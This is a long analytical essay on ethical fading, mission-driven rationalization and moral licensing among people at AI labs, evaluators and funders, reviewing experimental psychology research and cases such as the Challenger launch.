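# Ethical fading and mission-driven rationalization in AI safety organizations

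## What is being claimed, and about which organizations?

Ethical fading happens when people stop seeing the moral side of a decision and treat it as purely a business, technical or strategic choice. A manager focused on profitability or winning, two examples from Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical Fading*, may never notice the ethical question. In mission-driven rationalization, people notice the question but justify conduct they would otherwise reject by saying it serves an important cause. Critics, including some former employees, worry that both habits have developed in organizations that build, test and fund advanced AI in the name of making it safe. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) admitted to not appreciating "the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left" the AI company Anthropic.

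Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favors the conclusion one wants to reach. People can do this while being completely sincere. That makes motivated reasoning hard to test for, because someone doing it would truthfully report that the evidence had persuaded them.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong version of the claim is that a world-saving mission makes misconduct more likely than it would be in a similar organization without one. If humanity's survival is at stake, a broken promise or a misleading statement seems minor by comparison, and the colleagues best placed to object share that belief about the stakes. The weak version is only that a mission doesn't protect against misconduct. People at a mission-driven organization face pressure from deadlines, rivals, investors and bosses like everyone else, and they give in to it about as often.

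The strong claim implies the weak one, but equal rates of misconduct would support the weak claim and count against the strong one. Both could be false if missions attract unusually conscientious people. If only the weak claim is true, an AI lab needs the same controls as any bank or hospital. The strong claim would also mean that appealing to the mission during a hard decision is itself a warning sign, and that hiring for devotion adds to the risk.

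Research on charities comes closest to supporting the strong claim. *How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* (2023) draws on 34 interviews with staff and volunteers of nongovernmental organizations (NGOs), who described 151 cases of unethical behavior. It links 92% of the cases to an "NGO halo effect", in which an organization's moral goodness leads to wrongdoing. Moral naivety, the misplaced trust that good people need little watching, accounts for 45% of all cases. Another 25% involve moral superiority, where people rank the organization's own standards above outside laws and norms, and 22% involve moral justification, where the end excuses the means. Only moral justification is mission-driven rationalization in the strict sense.

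These are shares of the misconduct that interviewees described, so they don't show how often NGOs misbehave or whether a business would have done better. *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices* (De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein, 2025), a later study, introduced a scale for how far NGO personnel idealize their organization's mission, moral code and people, and found that more idealization went with more unethical behavior. This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, because people who have acted unethically for a cause have a reason to think highly of it.

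An old but useful comparison supports the weak claim. In the summer of 2007 the Ethics Resource Center, an American nonprofit, surveyed 3,452 employees by telephone, 558 of them at nonprofits. Its *2007 National Nonprofit Ethics Survey* (2008) reports that 55% of nonprofit employees had observed at least one kind of misconduct in the previous year, compared with 56% in business and 57% in government. These differences are well within the sampling error of about four points. Yet nonprofit employees were more likely to say that their jobs never conflicted with their values (45%, compared with 40% in business and 36% in government).

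The same series also gives some support to the opposite view, since nonprofits had done better than the other sectors in every earlier round, with a low of 43% in 2003. Part of the later rise may be due to the questionnaire, which covered nine kinds of misconduct in 2003 and 18 in 2007, though the Ethics Resource Center found an increase even relative to the number of kinds covered. Surveys like this one also count only the misconduct that employees notice, and people who chose their job on moral grounds may notice more.

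### The organizations

Among frontier labs, the developers of the most capable AI models, OpenAI and Anthropic have the founding missions that matter most here. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In its Charter, a public statement of principles, OpenAI says its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity. It also makes an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to AGI before OpenAI does.

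OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission and consider the interests of everyone with a stake in the company (OpenAI, *Our structure*). The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and at the time of the change held 26% of its stock, worth about $130 billion. The programmer Simon Willison compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings and found that the 2024 version was cut to a single sentence that no longer mentions safety (*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, 2026). The Charter still has a section on long-term safety, so the deletion is better evidence of how OpenAI chose to describe itself than of its obligations.

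Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told the reporter Beatrice Nolan, for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders were not serious enough about safety and not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Distrust of a rival was therefore part of Anthropic's reason for existing. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Put the mission first" among the company's values and describes the mission as "the final arbiter in our decisions". Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by the time it listed on the stock market in November 2026. It was worth about $1.76 trillion at the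 end of its first day of trading, though the share price has since fallen a long way.

External evaluators examine the labs' models, safety claims or incidents. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models.

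Much of the field's early money came from one funder, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and it has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion across many causes. It says it has supported AI safety since 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

Many of the people in these organizations have ties to effective altruism. The movement's introduction, *Find the best ways to help others*, describes it as a philosophy and a movement that use evidence and reason to do the most good. It is a loose network with no single organization in charge. Nolan recounts that its adherents came to see AI as one of humanity's most neglected risks. Many of Anthropic's early employees came from the movement.

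Organizations that hope to prevent an AI catastrophe cannot check their progress against a number the way a lead poisoning charity can by measuring lead in children's blood. Coefficient Giving acknowledges the general problem for goals such as reducing the risk of catastrophic bioterrorism, where it relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. An organization that cannot use results to test its beliefs about what serves its mission can hold a mistaken but convenient belief for a long time.

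### Misconduct, broken commitments and disputed strategy

Complaints about these organizations range from crimes to differences of opinion. Misconduct here means breaking a law, contract or public commitment, or misleading people who have a right to the truth. The clearest example close to AI safety is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent donor to effective altruist causes. A New York jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023.

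Broken voluntary commitments fall under the same definition but need separate treatment, because breaking one may not break a law, courts are unlikely to enforce them, and their wording is often loose. In 2023 the White House obtained eight such commitments from 15 AI companies, covering product safety before release, security and public trust. The companies said they would keep to them until regulation on the same issues came into force.

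Anthropic is a contested example. Its published Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards apply as its models become more capable, and the company removed from it a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Zarkesh counts this among the safety policies that gave way to competition. Openly withdrawing a promise is less serious than secretly failing to keep it, and one can reasonably deny that it is a breach at all, but anyone who relied on the promise has lost the assurance it gave them.

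Pursuing a disputed strategy is not in itself misconduct, even when the stakes are high. Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technical development and commercialization, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). OpenAI argues in its Charter that it must be at the cutting edge because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company has tried to create a "race to the top on safety" and remains true to its vision. At least one side is badly wrong about strategy, but that does not mean it has deceived anyone.

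The strategy does bear on the worry in one respect, because it makes staying ahead a condition of the mission. Commercial pressure and moral duty then lead to the same choices, so someone can give in to the pressure while feeling only a sense of duty.

### Five questions for each case

The same questions apply whether the case concerns a lab, an evaluator or a funder:

1. What did the organization or person owe or promise?
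2. What did they do?
3. What justification did they give at the time?
4. Who could have stopped it?
5. Would greed, competition or honest error explain the conduct as well?

The answer to the first question often depends on a commitment's exact wording. The White House commitments, as written in July 2023, covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) explains in detail. A company could release a weaker model with little testing and still comply with the letter of the commitments.

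Mission-driven rationalization requires that people used the mission to justify a decision when they made it. A reason that first appears in a later interview or memoir is weak evidence of that, and emails, board minutes and journals from the time are better. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), Ivan Vendrov, who worked at the company in 2022 and 2023, describes persuading himself to set aside his doubts about its work because his colleagues were brilliant and he could not win the arguments. He cautions that he wrote little down at the time and that his account over-represents emotionally intense moments, partly because they are easier to remember.

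The people who could have stopped a decision include directors, funders and regulators. At AI labs they also include the staff, whose skills are scarce enough to give them bargaining power. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticized. Curi also describes a limit to what OpenAI tolerates from its staff. The company fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information and said they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe.

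The fifth question is the hardest to answer and the one most often missing from accusations of rationalization. Employees and investors own large stakes in these companies, and a desire for money would explain much of the same conduct as excessive zeal. The two motives can also be hard to separate. Vendrov recalls a recruiter asking whether he would pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had done. For someone who has made such a pledge, a higher share price means more money for good causes, so a decision that raises it can feel generous.

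### Why cases cannot give a rate

A collection of cases cannot show how common misconduct is among mission-driven organizations, however carefully someone answers these questions. Failures attract reporters, prosecutors and memoirists, while organizations that keep difficult promises usually go unrecorded.

Suppose that 100 organizations have a grand mission and 100 do not, and that 12 in each group commit fraud. If investigators expose eight of the frauds at the mission-driven organizations but only four at the others, because hypocrisy makes a better story, the known cases will suggest that a mission doubles the risk of fraud, even though it has no effect in this example. The bias could also run the other way. Colleagues at mission-driven organizations who trust one another may not look for fraud, and loyal employees may keep quiet about it, so the known cases would understate the problem.

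Financial economists have a partial remedy. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its former clients came under much closer scrutiny, which exposed frauds already under way. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared how often fraud came to light at those firms and at others. They estimated that only about one-third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Many of the underlying cases ended in settlements, so "fraud" here includes alleged fraud. The method worked because they had a full list of companies, including honest ones, and a shock that hit some of them for reasons unrelated to their honesty. If fraud is that common among ordinary companies, one fraud among the organizations close to AI safety would not by itself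 show that the mission had made things worse.

No comparable list exists for AI safety. Even a complete one would be short, because there are few frontier labs, major evaluators or major funders. If one organization out of ten had committed fraud, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from below 1% to about 45%.

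## How do the ethics of a decision drop out of view?

The business ethics researchers Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick developed the idea of ethical fading to explain why people who act selfishly at work so often believe they kept to their principles. In their 2004 paper *Ethical Fading*, they blamed self-deception, which they called an "internal con game", and described four things that make it easier.

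Euphemism is the simplest way for the ethics of a decision to drop out of view. People who say they "greased the wheels", an example from Ethics Unwrapped, don't have to think about having paid a bribe. On a slippery slope, people judge each new practice against the last one instead of the original standard, so no single change looks large. Repetition also dulls any discomfort they felt at first.

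Errors about causation let people overlook their own part in a harm. They look for one person to blame instead of examining how the organization works, and they feel less responsible for what they failed to do than for what they did. An engineer who never asks whether anyone ran a test doesn't feel responsible when no one did. People also see decisions from their own viewpoint. They know their own good intentions and outsiders don't, so a decision can seem harmless to the people making it but evasive to someone who relied on a promise.

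Tenbrunsel and Messick concluded that ethics training does limited good if it ignores self-deception. People can't apply what they learned about resolving moral dilemmas if they don't notice that they are facing one.

### Before, during and after a decision

*Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) adds a timeline, dividing a decision into prediction, action and recollection. When people predict how they will behave, the "should" self dominates, so they think about the kind of person they hope to be and expect to act well. When they act, the "want" self dominates, and they consider what makes sense right now. Afterward the "should" self returns, and they remember their conduct as closer to their values than it was. They therefore learn little from the experience and go into the next decision just as confident.

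At an AI lab, writing a safety policy belongs to the prediction phase. The writers may sincerely describe what they expect to do about a model that doesn't exist yet, with no launch date at stake, but their sincerity is poor evidence of what the lab will do when a rival is about to release a better model.

The theory depends on people behaving differently depending on the kind of decision they think they face. Weber, Kopelman and Messick, in *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*, argue that people first ask what kind of situation they are in and then apply the rules that seem to fit it. Andrews (2009), in *Investigating the Effects of Rewards and Reward-Based Messages in Social Dilemmas*, describes a well-known experiment in which cooperation was more than twice as high when a game was called the "Community Game" as when the same game was called the "Wall Street Game".

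### When a small fine makes things worse

The best-known evidence for ethical fading predates the theory. *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) reports three studies of how inspections and penalties affect cooperation. In the pollution scenario, participants played plant managers who decided how much to run equipment that protected the public but was expensive to operate. Some faced a weak system of inspections and fines, and others faced none.

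In the first two studies, people who faced a weak penalty cooperated less than people who faced none. The second study's participants tended to see an ethical decision when there was no fine and a business decision when there was one, which probably explains the difference. Tenbrunsel and Messick proposed that people use the existence of a penalty to judge what kind of choice they have, and that its size matters only once they have started to calculate, at which point a small fine gives them a low price for polluting.

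Offers of money may work the same way. Andrews describes a survey in which 50.8% of Swiss citizens supported a nuclear waste repository in their town, but only 24.6% did when the researchers added a payment from the government. The payment may have led people to see the repository as a bad deal rather than a civic duty.

This evidence doesn't show that penalties usually backfire. Andrews also cites a 1995 experiment in which penalties increased cooperation. In *When Do Punishment Institutions Work?*, Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson (2015) found that punishment could reduce cooperation in a laboratory game, but the reduction disappeared when they made the punishment more powerful. Their result fits the idea that weak penalties are the risky ones, but it doesn't show that cooperation fell because people saw the decision differently.

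Sooy (2016), in *How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance*, tested another remedy. He gave 480 experienced participants either the pollution scenario or one about disclosing bad news to investors, and varied the penalty for breaking the rules. Having to admit fault as well as pay made participants more likely to see the choice as an ethical one and to comply, but only when the penalty fell on the manager personally rather than on the company. Every group faced a fine, so he did not retest the original comparison between a small fine and none.

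The 1999 experiment appears never to have had a direct replication, a serious weakness in such an often-cited result. Replication Index, a website about research credibility, reports that only about half of the originally significant findings replicated in a 2026 project by Tyner and colleagues. One failed replication that year was on a related topic, the effect of moral framing in a laboratory bribery game, which Banerjee had studied in *On the interpretation of bribery in a laboratory corruption game* (2016). The claim that small fines can reduce cooperation is plausible, but it needs a new test before anyone bases a law on it.

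If the claim is right, the worst rule for an AI lab is one with a trivial penalty and little checking. A fine worth an hour of revenue encourages managers to compare it with the value of launching a week earlier. Likewise, if a team can skip a safety review by filling in an exception form, people will soon treat the form as the requirement. A regulator would do better to impose a large penalty or require a named executive to admit the breach in public.

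### Small steps and sudden jumps

Welsh, Ordóñez, Snyder and colleagues' *The Slippery Slope* (2015) reports four experiments on whether people cheat more when temptation grows slowly. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 college students worked on math problems over three rounds, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. One group earned $2.50 per correct answer in every round. Another earned nothing for two rounds and then $2.50. For the third group, the rate rose from $0.25 to $1.00 to $2.50. The researchers used hidden codes on the worksheets to identify who had cheated. Students whose pay rose gradually cheated at twice the rate of the others.

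One possible remedy is to put people in a "prevention focus", a vigilant state of mind in which they think about what could go wrong. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill* reports that the team reduced the effect this way.

Nils Köbis and colleagues at VU Amsterdam, by contrast, found that serious corruption can come all at once. Köbis told PsyPost that people may be reluctant to act corruptly repeatedly and may prefer to take one large benefit at once. Jacobs reports in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* that this conclusion rests on four experiments, as many as Welsh and colleagues ran. The two sets of results may be compatible. Welsh and colleagues gradually raised the temptation themselves, whereas someone who can choose between many small wrongs and one big one may find the big one easier to live with.

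Some people also stop deciding case by case. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, asked 36 students to judge which side of a box held more dots, but paid them ten times as much for answering "right" as for answering "left", whether or not the answer was true. Nineteen eventually began giving the better-paid answer every time and continued until the end of the task. They switched at points ranging from the third trial to the 89th, and answered much faster afterward. They may have sped up because they had stopped thinking about honesty, or because they had firmly decided to cheat. This line of research needs particular care because a study of honesty pledges that Ariely wrote with four others was retracted by its journal in 2021 over fabricated data, though he denies fabricating any.

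A lab that guards only against gradual decline could therefore miss the single large breach that people justify as a one-time emergency.

### Reports that nobody believes

Most of these experiments involve students and small sums, but a study of US Army officers shows something like fading among professionals who take honor seriously. For *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) talked with scores of officers about how they coped with more mandatory tasks than they could complete. An earlier Army study had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of required training into 256 available days. It was rarely acceptable to admit that a unit had skipped some of the training, so officers reported the skipped training as done.

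Many officers at first denied this. One captain said they had never knowingly given a false report. After about 20 minutes, the officers usually started to talk about "fudging", "massaging" or "checking the box", and then found it easier to admit to false reporting. One squad of nine had its smartest member take an online course nine times, once in each soldier's name. Pentagon staff knew the figures they received were wrong, and some had sent in false figures themselves in earlier jobs.

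Wong and Gerras add two causes of fading to the list from 2004. The first is the number of signatures the Army demands, which leads officers to treat their word as a tool for getting past the bureaucracy. The second is distance from the person receiving the report. An officer who could never lie to a superior face to face about whether a unit had finished its training might tick a box to make the same false claim. Safety staff who sign dozens of attestations for every model release work under similar conditions.

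Some of the officers, however, saw the ethical question clearly. A captain described falsifying a report about a roadside bomb so that the Army wouldn't evacuate a lieutenant for a possible brain injury. The unit was in the middle of a handover, and the captain believed soldiers would die without a leader. This was mission-driven rationalization, and it may have been the right choice. But officers also used the troops' welfare to justify lies that helped careers. An officer who honestly reported 85% completion would look bad beside rivals who all reported 100%.

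Wong and Gerras don't estimate how often officers lie, and people who agree to a long discussion of dishonesty may not be typical. The study is useful because it shows how a group can hold strict views about honesty and still routinely sign false statements. One captain also worried that, because nobody could discuss the practice openly, each officer had to decide alone which lies were acceptable.

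### The Challenger launch

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found a different kind of drift among engineers whose job was to look for danger. She studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The design allowed for no damage to the O-rings, but when engineers found erosion on one after a flight in 1981, they analyzed it, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and carried on. Later flights brought more damage, and the engineers widened their idea of acceptable risk to include it. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

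On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers disputed their reasoning. During a private discussion, a senior Thiokol manager told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its objection.

That remark was a very clear request to see a safety decision as a business one. Vaughan's larger argument, though, is that people kept considering safety while their standard for it changed, which is not quite fading. The engineers discussed the risk at review after review, and in her account NASA's managers mostly followed their own procedures. An AI lab's standard could change in the same way if it treated every release that caused no visible disaster as proof that its last exception had been safe.

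Ethical standards also depend on where someone works. *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (Pierce and Snyder, 2008) analyzed more than three million vehicle emissions tests and found that inspectors who moved between firms adjusted their behavior to each one. Similarly, someone who was strict at one AI lab may become less so after moving to another.

### Not seeing and excusing

Fading is easy to confuse with moral disengagement, Albert Bandura's name for the mental steps that let people do harm without guilt. Moore (2016), in *Always the hero to ourselves*, gives an example from her own teaching. A business student wrote that he would never steal, then wrote that he took a newspaper from Starbucks every day without paying. He used three of Bandura's steps to defend this. He said he was resisting a greedy corporation (moral justification), that the loss was tiny (distorting the consequences), and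 that this was his "new Starbucks purchasing policy" (euphemism). When Moore pointed out the contradiction, he insisted that taking the paper wasn't theft.

The student thought about theft and had an excuse for it, whereas if the ethics had faded, he would not have thought about theft at all. Mission-driven rationalization also works through excuses, but the excuse is humanity's survival rather than resistance to Starbucks. The difference between fading and rationalization matters because a reminder should help someone who has overlooked the ethical issue, but someone with a stock of excuses will simply use one. Fading and rationalization can also occur together. Wong and Gerras think that fading removes most of an officer's doubts and that excuses deal with the rest.

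The evidence for a slippery slope fits Bandura's account better than it fits fading. According to Reeck and Ariely, Welsh and colleagues measured, just before the last round, how much participants justified their conduct, and those who justified it more also cheated more. People who justify their conduct have presumably noticed that it needs justifying.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a lab has published a policy promising to test every new model for at least 30 days before release to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A competitor is about to launch.

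1. The release plan doesn't mention the 30 days. It has an "evaluation window", which a manager proposes to "right-size".
2. The tests took 27 days for one earlier model and 24 for the next, because the team dropped some that overlapped. The manager now suggests 20. Everyone at the meeting compares 20 with 24.
3. The testers assume that executives have approved the schedule. The executives assume that the testers would object if 20 days were too few. Both groups blame a late delivery of computers, so nobody feels that they decided anything.
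4. At the final review, people who have worked nights and weekends to make the model safe ask one another whether they are comfortable with the risk. They are, and the lab announces that it has "completed its pre-release evaluations".

Twenty days may have been enough, and no one has said anything literally false. But a health official who relied on the policy would say that the lab broke its promise. The lab could have avoided a charge of concealment by announcing before the release that it was replacing 30 days with 20 and explaining why, though critics might still have called that a bad policy.

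### How could anyone tell?

Suppose instead that the manager remembered the 30 days all along and chose the words "evaluation window" to hide them. The plan, the minutes and the announcement could be identical in both cases. Euphemism can be a sign of fading, but people also use it to conceal things on purpose.

Laboratory results can be just as ambiguous. In one study, negotiators who could win $100 misrepresented their position more than those who could win $1. Earlier researchers took this for deliberate calculation, but Rees and colleagues suggest that the larger prize may have made the negotiators lose sight of the ethics, which also fits the result. Their opening example is awkward for them too, because it describes people who noticed something before they stopped wondering about it. They quote a trader on Bernard Madoff's fraudulent fund, who recalled that everyone knew such steady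 returns were statistically impossible and then said, "You'd stop yourself from wondering."

Psychologists have struggled to prove self-deception even in the laboratory. Moore describes a strict test that requires a person to hold two contradictory beliefs at once, be unaware of doing so, and have a motive. Most research on self-deception doesn't meet that test.

A more practical test is to vary how much time people have to think. Rees and colleagues cite an experiment in which negotiators facing a loss lied more and sought more inside information than those facing a gain, but only under time pressure. We would expect this if the wrongdoing was largely automatic, since a deliberate cheat has no reason to stop when given more time to plan.

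Investigators can look for similar signs in an organization's records. An early draft that mentions the promise, followed by a final version that leaves it out, suggests that someone saw the ethical problem. So do requests to move a discussion off email and repeated requests for reassurance. When Hewlett-Packard hunted for the source of boardroom leaks in the mid-2000s, its private detectives impersonated directors to get their phone records. Moore recounts that senior officials kept asking the legal department about the tactic until they heard that it wasn't technically illegal.

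A lab can also make the distinction easier to draw before anything goes wrong by requiring teams to answer in writing, whenever a safety plan changes, "Which public commitments does this affect?" The question should remind a team that had merely lost sight of the ethics. If the team writes "none" when the policy plainly says 30 days, anyone involved will find it much harder to claim later that they never thought about it.

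## Does doing good license people to do wrong?

A team that remembers its promise may still break it if its members feel they have earned some leeway. Moral licensing means behaving worse after doing something good or getting credit for it. If the effect is real and large, it supports the strong claim that a world-saving mission makes misconduct more likely, because people working on one can feel they are doing good just by going to work.

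### Credits and credentials

Psychologists have two main explanations for licensing. In the moral credits model, good deeds are like bank deposits and bad deeds like withdrawals. People know that the bad deed is bad, but feel their earlier good deed entitles them to it. In the moral credentials model, the good deed changes how people interpret their later behavior. Once a manager has shown that he isn't sexist, choosing a man for a job no longer looks like sexism to him, and he expects others to agree.

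An AI researcher relying on moral credits might think, "I've given years to safety, so I can overlook this problem." One relying on moral credentials might think, "I care about safety, so this can't be reckless." Credentials are more like ethical fading, because the later act no longer seems wrong to the researcher.

The credentials idea comes from *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001). In the first experiment, 200 Princeton students completed an anonymous survey. One group judged whether five statements, such as "Most women are not really smart", were right or wrong. A second group saw the same statements with "some" in place of "most", which made them harder to reject, and a third saw no statements. Everyone then imagined running a small cement company that needed someone to visit building sites and bargain with foremen, and said whether the job suited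 one sex better.

On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference, the "most" group averaged 4.8 in favor of a man, compared with 4.3 for the "some" group and 4.5 for students who saw no statements. Rejecting blatant sexism had apparently freed students to favor a man. Only the male students showed the effect, which Monin and Miller hadn't predicted. They suspected that the statements had insulted the women. They also had 39 other men rate how ambiguous the statements were, without accepting or rejecting them. These men didn't show the effect, so merely reading sexist remarks doesn't explain the result.

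Monin and Miller thought the men in their study already believed the job suited a man and now felt free to say so. Credentials may therefore make people franker, which isn't always bad. For example, a well-known safety advocate at an AI lab might feel able to argue openly for a risky release, and doing so isn't misconduct.

### A shrinking effect

Many similar experiments followed. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect of d = 0.31, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.31 standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Published studies tended to show larger effects than unpublished ones, an early sign that null results were going unpublished.

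Some of the same researchers had already failed to reproduce a prominent result. Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin reported in 2009 that people who wrote about themselves using words such as "fair" and "generous" then gave less to charity than people who used neutral words. Their groups had only 14 to 17 people each. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues, 2014) repeated the test with 105, 150 and 940 participants and found no licensing in any of the three studies. Combining the old and new results gave d = 0.07, with a 95% interval from -0.20 to 0.35. Between 44% and 56% of participants in the new studies ignored the instructions, for example by writing about someone else, but the studies still found no licensing when these participants were excluded.

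Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to estimate what the average licensing effect would be if every study had been published. A small study can usually reach statistical significance only if its effect looks large, so a literature that favors significant results will contain many small studies with large effects. One method fits a line to each study's effect against its margin of error and extends it to a hypothetical study with no error. That gave d = -0.05, or no licensing. The other method estimates how often non-significant results get published and adjusts the average accordingly, which gave d = 0.18. Kuper and Bott warned that the first estimate might be too low and the second too high.

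Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, objected that earlier reviews had included only studies in which researchers predicted licensing. They added studies in which one good deed might lead to another, for a total of 217 effects and 31,242 participants. Licensing was reliable, with an effect size of 0.25, only when researchers measured a bad act, such as cheating, rather than a failure to do something good, such as giving less to charity. Bad acts are the more relevant outcome for a lab that might mislead the public.

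They also found that people who had first done something bad were more likely to do something good afterward, and that one bad act didn't reliably lead to another. This fits poorly with the idea of a slippery slope, though the slippery-slope experiments raised the temptation step by step and most of these studies did not.

Attempts to replicate Monin and Miller's finding have had mixed results. Ferguson and colleagues recount that a 2016 project across many laboratories found the effect, but at d = 0.15 instead of the original 0.87. A later replication, Xiao and colleagues' *Licensing via Credentials* (2024), found no consistent credential effect, and FORRT's catalog of replications lists it as a failure in the entry *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*. In *Moral credentials and the 2020 democratic presidential primary*, two experiments with more than 2,000 participants each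 found no sign that endorsing a woman for president freed Democrats to favor men.

The most negative findings come from *Moral Licensing*, in which Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues repeated studies drawn at random from the literature, online and with samples 2.5 times as large. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but only 8% of the replications. Another 20% of the replications showed the opposite effect, and 72% showed neither. The typical original study had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in its replication.

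### When someone is watching

Rotella and colleagues (2025) argue in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* that licensing is mainly about reputation, which would explain these failures. People who have shown others that they are decent can behave slightly worse without damaging their reputation. If so, licensing should be strong in front of an experimenter and weak or absent when people are alone at a computer, as they were in many recent replications.

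They tested this on 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. Coders rated how visible participants were in each study that gave enough information, and the team estimated the effects before and after correcting for publication bias.

| Visibility of participants | Effects | People | g before correction | g after correction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not observed | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | -0.01 (-0.08 to 0.00) |
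| Others present, or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 (-0.11 to 0.05) |
| Explicitly observed | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 (0.00 to 0.79) |

The measure g is d with a small adjustment for sample size. The average effect across all the experiments was 0.21 before correction and about zero after it. After correction, licensing remained only in studies where participants knew that someone would see what they did, and there the evidence favored an effect over no effect by about nine to one.

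To see how large 0.51 is, imagine picking one person at random from the licensed group and one from the control group. Suppose the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that a higher score means worse behavior. The gap between the two people's scores then has an average of 0.51 standard deviations and its own standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The licensed person scores higher whenever the gap is above zero, and the probability of that is

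Φ(0.51 ÷ √2) = Φ(0.36) ≈ 0.64,

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The licensed person would therefore behave worse about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if licensing had no effect. The ends of the interval, 0.00 and 0.79, correspond to 50% and 71%.

This result is promising but fragile, because it depends on 11 effects averaging about 50 people each, and small studies are the most likely to overestimate effects. The statistical test found only weak signs of publication bias, but it isn't very sensitive with so few effects. Studies with an observer may also differ from the rest in other ways, since nobody assigned observation at random across studies. Monin and Miller's third experiment is evidence against the result, since credentials worked there even when the audience didn't know about them, though Kuper and Bott count only 21 participants in it. A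 large experiment that randomly assigned people to act alone or in front of someone would be a much better test.

### An employer's good deeds

List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, tested licensing in a real but unusual job. They hired more than 1,500 people for short jobs and told some of them about the employer's charitable giving. The number who shirked was 24% higher when workers were told about the giving. In their earlier working paper, which covered more than 3,000 workers, the increase was 20%.

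Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes an experiment in which workers transcribed images online without knowing they were in a study. They could cheat by taking the part of their pay that came in advance and doing nothing, or by falsely reporting that an image was unreadable. Some were told that the employer would donate to UNICEF's education programs. Cheating was most common when the message described the donation as made "on behalf of" the workers, which raised the number of cheaters by 30% compared with no message.

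That wording may have been essential. Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, note that the working paper's main results were statistically significant only when the message gave workers a share of the credit. Their own field experiment found the opposite effect. They paid online workers to make market research calls to numbers that the researchers secretly controlled, so they knew which calls had taken place. Workers who heard about the employer's good works falsely reported 0.65 fewer calls out of five, about the same improvement as from signing an honor code. The message did not reduce workers' claims for bonuses they hadn't earned.

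Both results could be correct. People may feel worse about cheating an employer who does good, but feel freer to cheat when the good deed is partly their own. Staff at an AI lab hear both that the company is good and that they personally are protecting humanity, so we can't predict from these experiments whether they would cheat more or less. List himself told Mic that remote workers looking for extra cash may differ from full-time staff at a socially responsible firm.

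A bigger gap is that both experiments measured cheating against the employer, whereas the main worry about AI labs is misconduct on the employer's behalf. A lab's staff could file honest expense claims and still mislead a regulator.

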